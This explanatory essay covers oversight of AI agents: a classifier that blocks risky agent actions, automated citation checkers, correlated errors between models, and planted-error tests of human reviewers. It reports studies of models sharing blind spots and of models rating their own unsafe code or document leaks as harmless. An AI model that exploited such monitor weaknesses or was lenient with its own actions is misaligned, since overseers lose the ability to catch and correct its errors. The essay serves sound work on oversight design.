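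Some companies had started to build their own versions. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had a small model approve routine actions and send sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when auto mode appeared. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one blocked action. The classifier therefore intervenes fairly often, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the blocks were right. Anthropic also chose which customers to feature.

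### Checking citations automatically

Software can also check citations before an answer reaches the reader. It can find out whether a source exists by opening the link or searching a database of court cases. Deciding whether the source supports the sentence that cites it takes judgement, so developers use another AI model for that.

These models make mistakes. In 2024, Yifei Li and colleagues introduced AttributionBench, a set of claims paired with sources, to measure how well models judge whether a source supports a claim. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80%. Newer models probably do better, but the old figure is useful as an example. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 citations don't support their claims, close to the rate Seo and colleagues found, and that the checker correctly judges 80% of the good citations and 80% of the bad ones.

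| | Source doesn't support the claim | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 560 |

The checker finds 240 of the 300 bad citations. Readers who opened a random 1% of the citations would find about three, even if they recognised every problem. But more than a third of the checker's flags are wrong, and almost 10% of the citations it passes are bad.

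A product could use the flags to correct or remove a claim before anyone sees it. If it only displays a warning, the reader still has to act on it. Marking the other citations "verified" would be risky because readers might stop doubting them, even though a source can support a false claim.

Automatic checking is at least practical at scale. Seo and colleagues used a model for a comparison that would take one person about eight years at a minute per citation.

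### Whether this is still human oversight

Someone who starts an agent in auto mode and goes to lunch is neither monitoring it nor ready to intervene, so they aren't overseeing it in Gaube and colleagues' sense. The classifier may still protect them better than their own approvals would.

People still decide what the classifier should stop. Anthropic writes the fixed part of its instructions, including how to judge whether a user has consented. Users and administrators can change which services count as trusted, what is blocked and which exceptions are allowed. Those who keep the defaults let Anthropic decide which risks are acceptable. That may be sensible, since Anthropic has seen many more failures than any one user, but Anthropic doesn't know which files are essential to a particular business.

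Claude Code also notifies users when the classifier blocks an action and lists the action under a "Recently blocked" tab, where they can still approve it. Looking at the list is optional, so people may neglect it as they neglect audit logs. The list also contains only blocked actions, so finding one that the classifier wrongly allowed would still mean checking a sample of the allowed actions.

Some users combine automatic review with their own. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. The Nuro engineer personally approves his agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. People may well answer prompts more carefully when they get a handful of important ones instead of hundreds of routine ones, though nobody seems to have measured this.

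### When the checker has the same blind spot

An automatic checker is much less useful if it misses the same errors that the agent makes. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share *p* of errors, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

*p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of 1,000 errors and their misses are unrelated, 10 errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 55 get past. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches none of the 100 errors the first misses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.5, any number of similar reviewers is worth no more than two independent ones.

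Models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

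In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes everyone wrong together, but this raises the correlation among people too. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that asking one model repeatedly gives almost identical judgements. Different models' judgements were less alike, but their errors still overlapped substantially.

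A model can also be too lenient with its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same actions both in a new conversation and in a follow-up to the conversation where the actions took place. In one experiment, a model was five times more likely to approve unsafe code in the follow-up. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the follow-up. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself.

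Auto mode avoids the worst of this because its classifier runs separately, without access to the agent's explanations. But the classifier and the agent normally both use Anthropic models, and if the usual classifier is unavailable, the agent's own model may review its actions.

Using a different company's model as the checker should help somewhat, but giving the checker different evidence may help more. Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins of dangerous tasks when it was given only the conversation and the command. When it was also given what the command had done, it blocked 1.0%, and fewer dangerous tasks ended in harm.

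Shared mistakes are most dangerous when models also decide whether to involve a person. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) examines systems that sort computer security alerts and call a human only when the models disagree. If all the models make the same mistake, they agree, and no human sees the case. Sending people a random sample of the cases where the models agree would give them some chance of finding such mistakes.

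### Planted errors in airport screening

People who review AI systems also need checking, and airports have long tested their security screeners during ordinary work. In a method known as threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that screeners who don't respond within a set time see a message that they missed a projected image. They also see a message when they correctly detect one. If they raise the alarm when the machine has added nothing, they are told so, and the object may be real.

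*One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle of threat image projection to earlier ideas about monitoring radar and inspecting factory goods. Many countries now require airports to use it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The projected images show which screeners need more training. They also make threats less rare, which should help screeners notice them.

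The scores seem to measure a real ability. At one European airport, screeners' results on projected images predicted how well they caught real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them. About 100 projected images per screener gave a reasonably reliable individual score if the images were difficult enough.

The method can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which the detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The first drop was only 2%, but the decline sped up as the shift went on. An employer could use such results to decide when people need a break.

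Unrealistic images weaken the check, because a screener who learns to recognise their flaws could score well without getting better at finding bombs. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample of the images, 24% showed visible flaws.

Planting errors in AI output is in some ways harder than planting them in airport scans. An airport can use the same picture of a gun in scans of thousands of bags, but a mistake in a contract or a program has to fit the surrounding text. The error must also be harmless if the reviewer misses it. Anthropic did this with its testers by changing only the text of the prompt. A hospital that planted a wrong dose in a draft letter would need a reliable way to remove it before the letter went out.

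### How many planted errors are enough

A few planted errors reveal little about one reviewer. The table shows the chance that a reviewer misses every planted error, assuming that all are equally hard to catch and that missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing the next.

| Planted errors | Reviewer who catches 5% | Reviewer who catches 20% | Reviewer who catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 3% |
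| 10 | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.2% | 0.0001% |

A reviewer who misses all five errors could easily be one who usually catches 20% of errors. A reviewer who misses all 20 almost certainly catches fewer than half, because someone who usually catches half would miss all 20 only about once in a million tests.

Twenty planted errors are enough to identify reviewers who hardly look, but too few to rank the rest. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

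If one output in 200 contains a planted error and a reviewer handles 100 outputs a day, collecting data on 20 planted errors takes 40 working days. Planting more errors would be quicker, but reviewers might then do better than in normal work, where errors are rarer.

### Second reviews and timing

In random re-review, a second person checks a random sample of approved outputs, ideally without knowing what the first person decided. This finds real mistakes, so nobody has to invent realistic ones, but it takes a lot of work when mistakes are rare. If 1% of approved outputs still contain an error, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The second reviewer would have to check about 2,000 outputs to encounter 20 with errors.

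A company can also require two people to approve every important action. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch 75%. But if each relaxes because the other is looking, and their individual catch rates fall to 25%, together they catch 44%, less than the 50% one careful person would catch alone. The company could plant errors to find out whether this is happening.

Timing is easier to monitor because the software already records it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

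Very short approval times are the most informative. Nobody can read a 400-word plan in two seconds, so an approval that quick is evidence that the reviewer didn't read it. A longer time proves little, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. If a company sets a minimum time, reviewers can wait that long without reading.

People can game planted errors too, for instance by rejecting everything, so a fair test must also measure how often they reject good work. Colleagues may warn one another about errors they recognise, so a company that reuses the same few examples will measure who has heard about them.

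Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They propose that a reviewer who misses a planted error should get a break, a change of task or more training. If reviewers are punished for misses, they have a strong reason to protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful.

An employer who only wants to know whether oversight works could report results for a whole team. Ten reviewers need two planted errors each to reach a total of 20, and no individual's score has to leave the system. The employer couldn't tell which reviewer needed help, but would know whether the team was catching half the errors or almost none.
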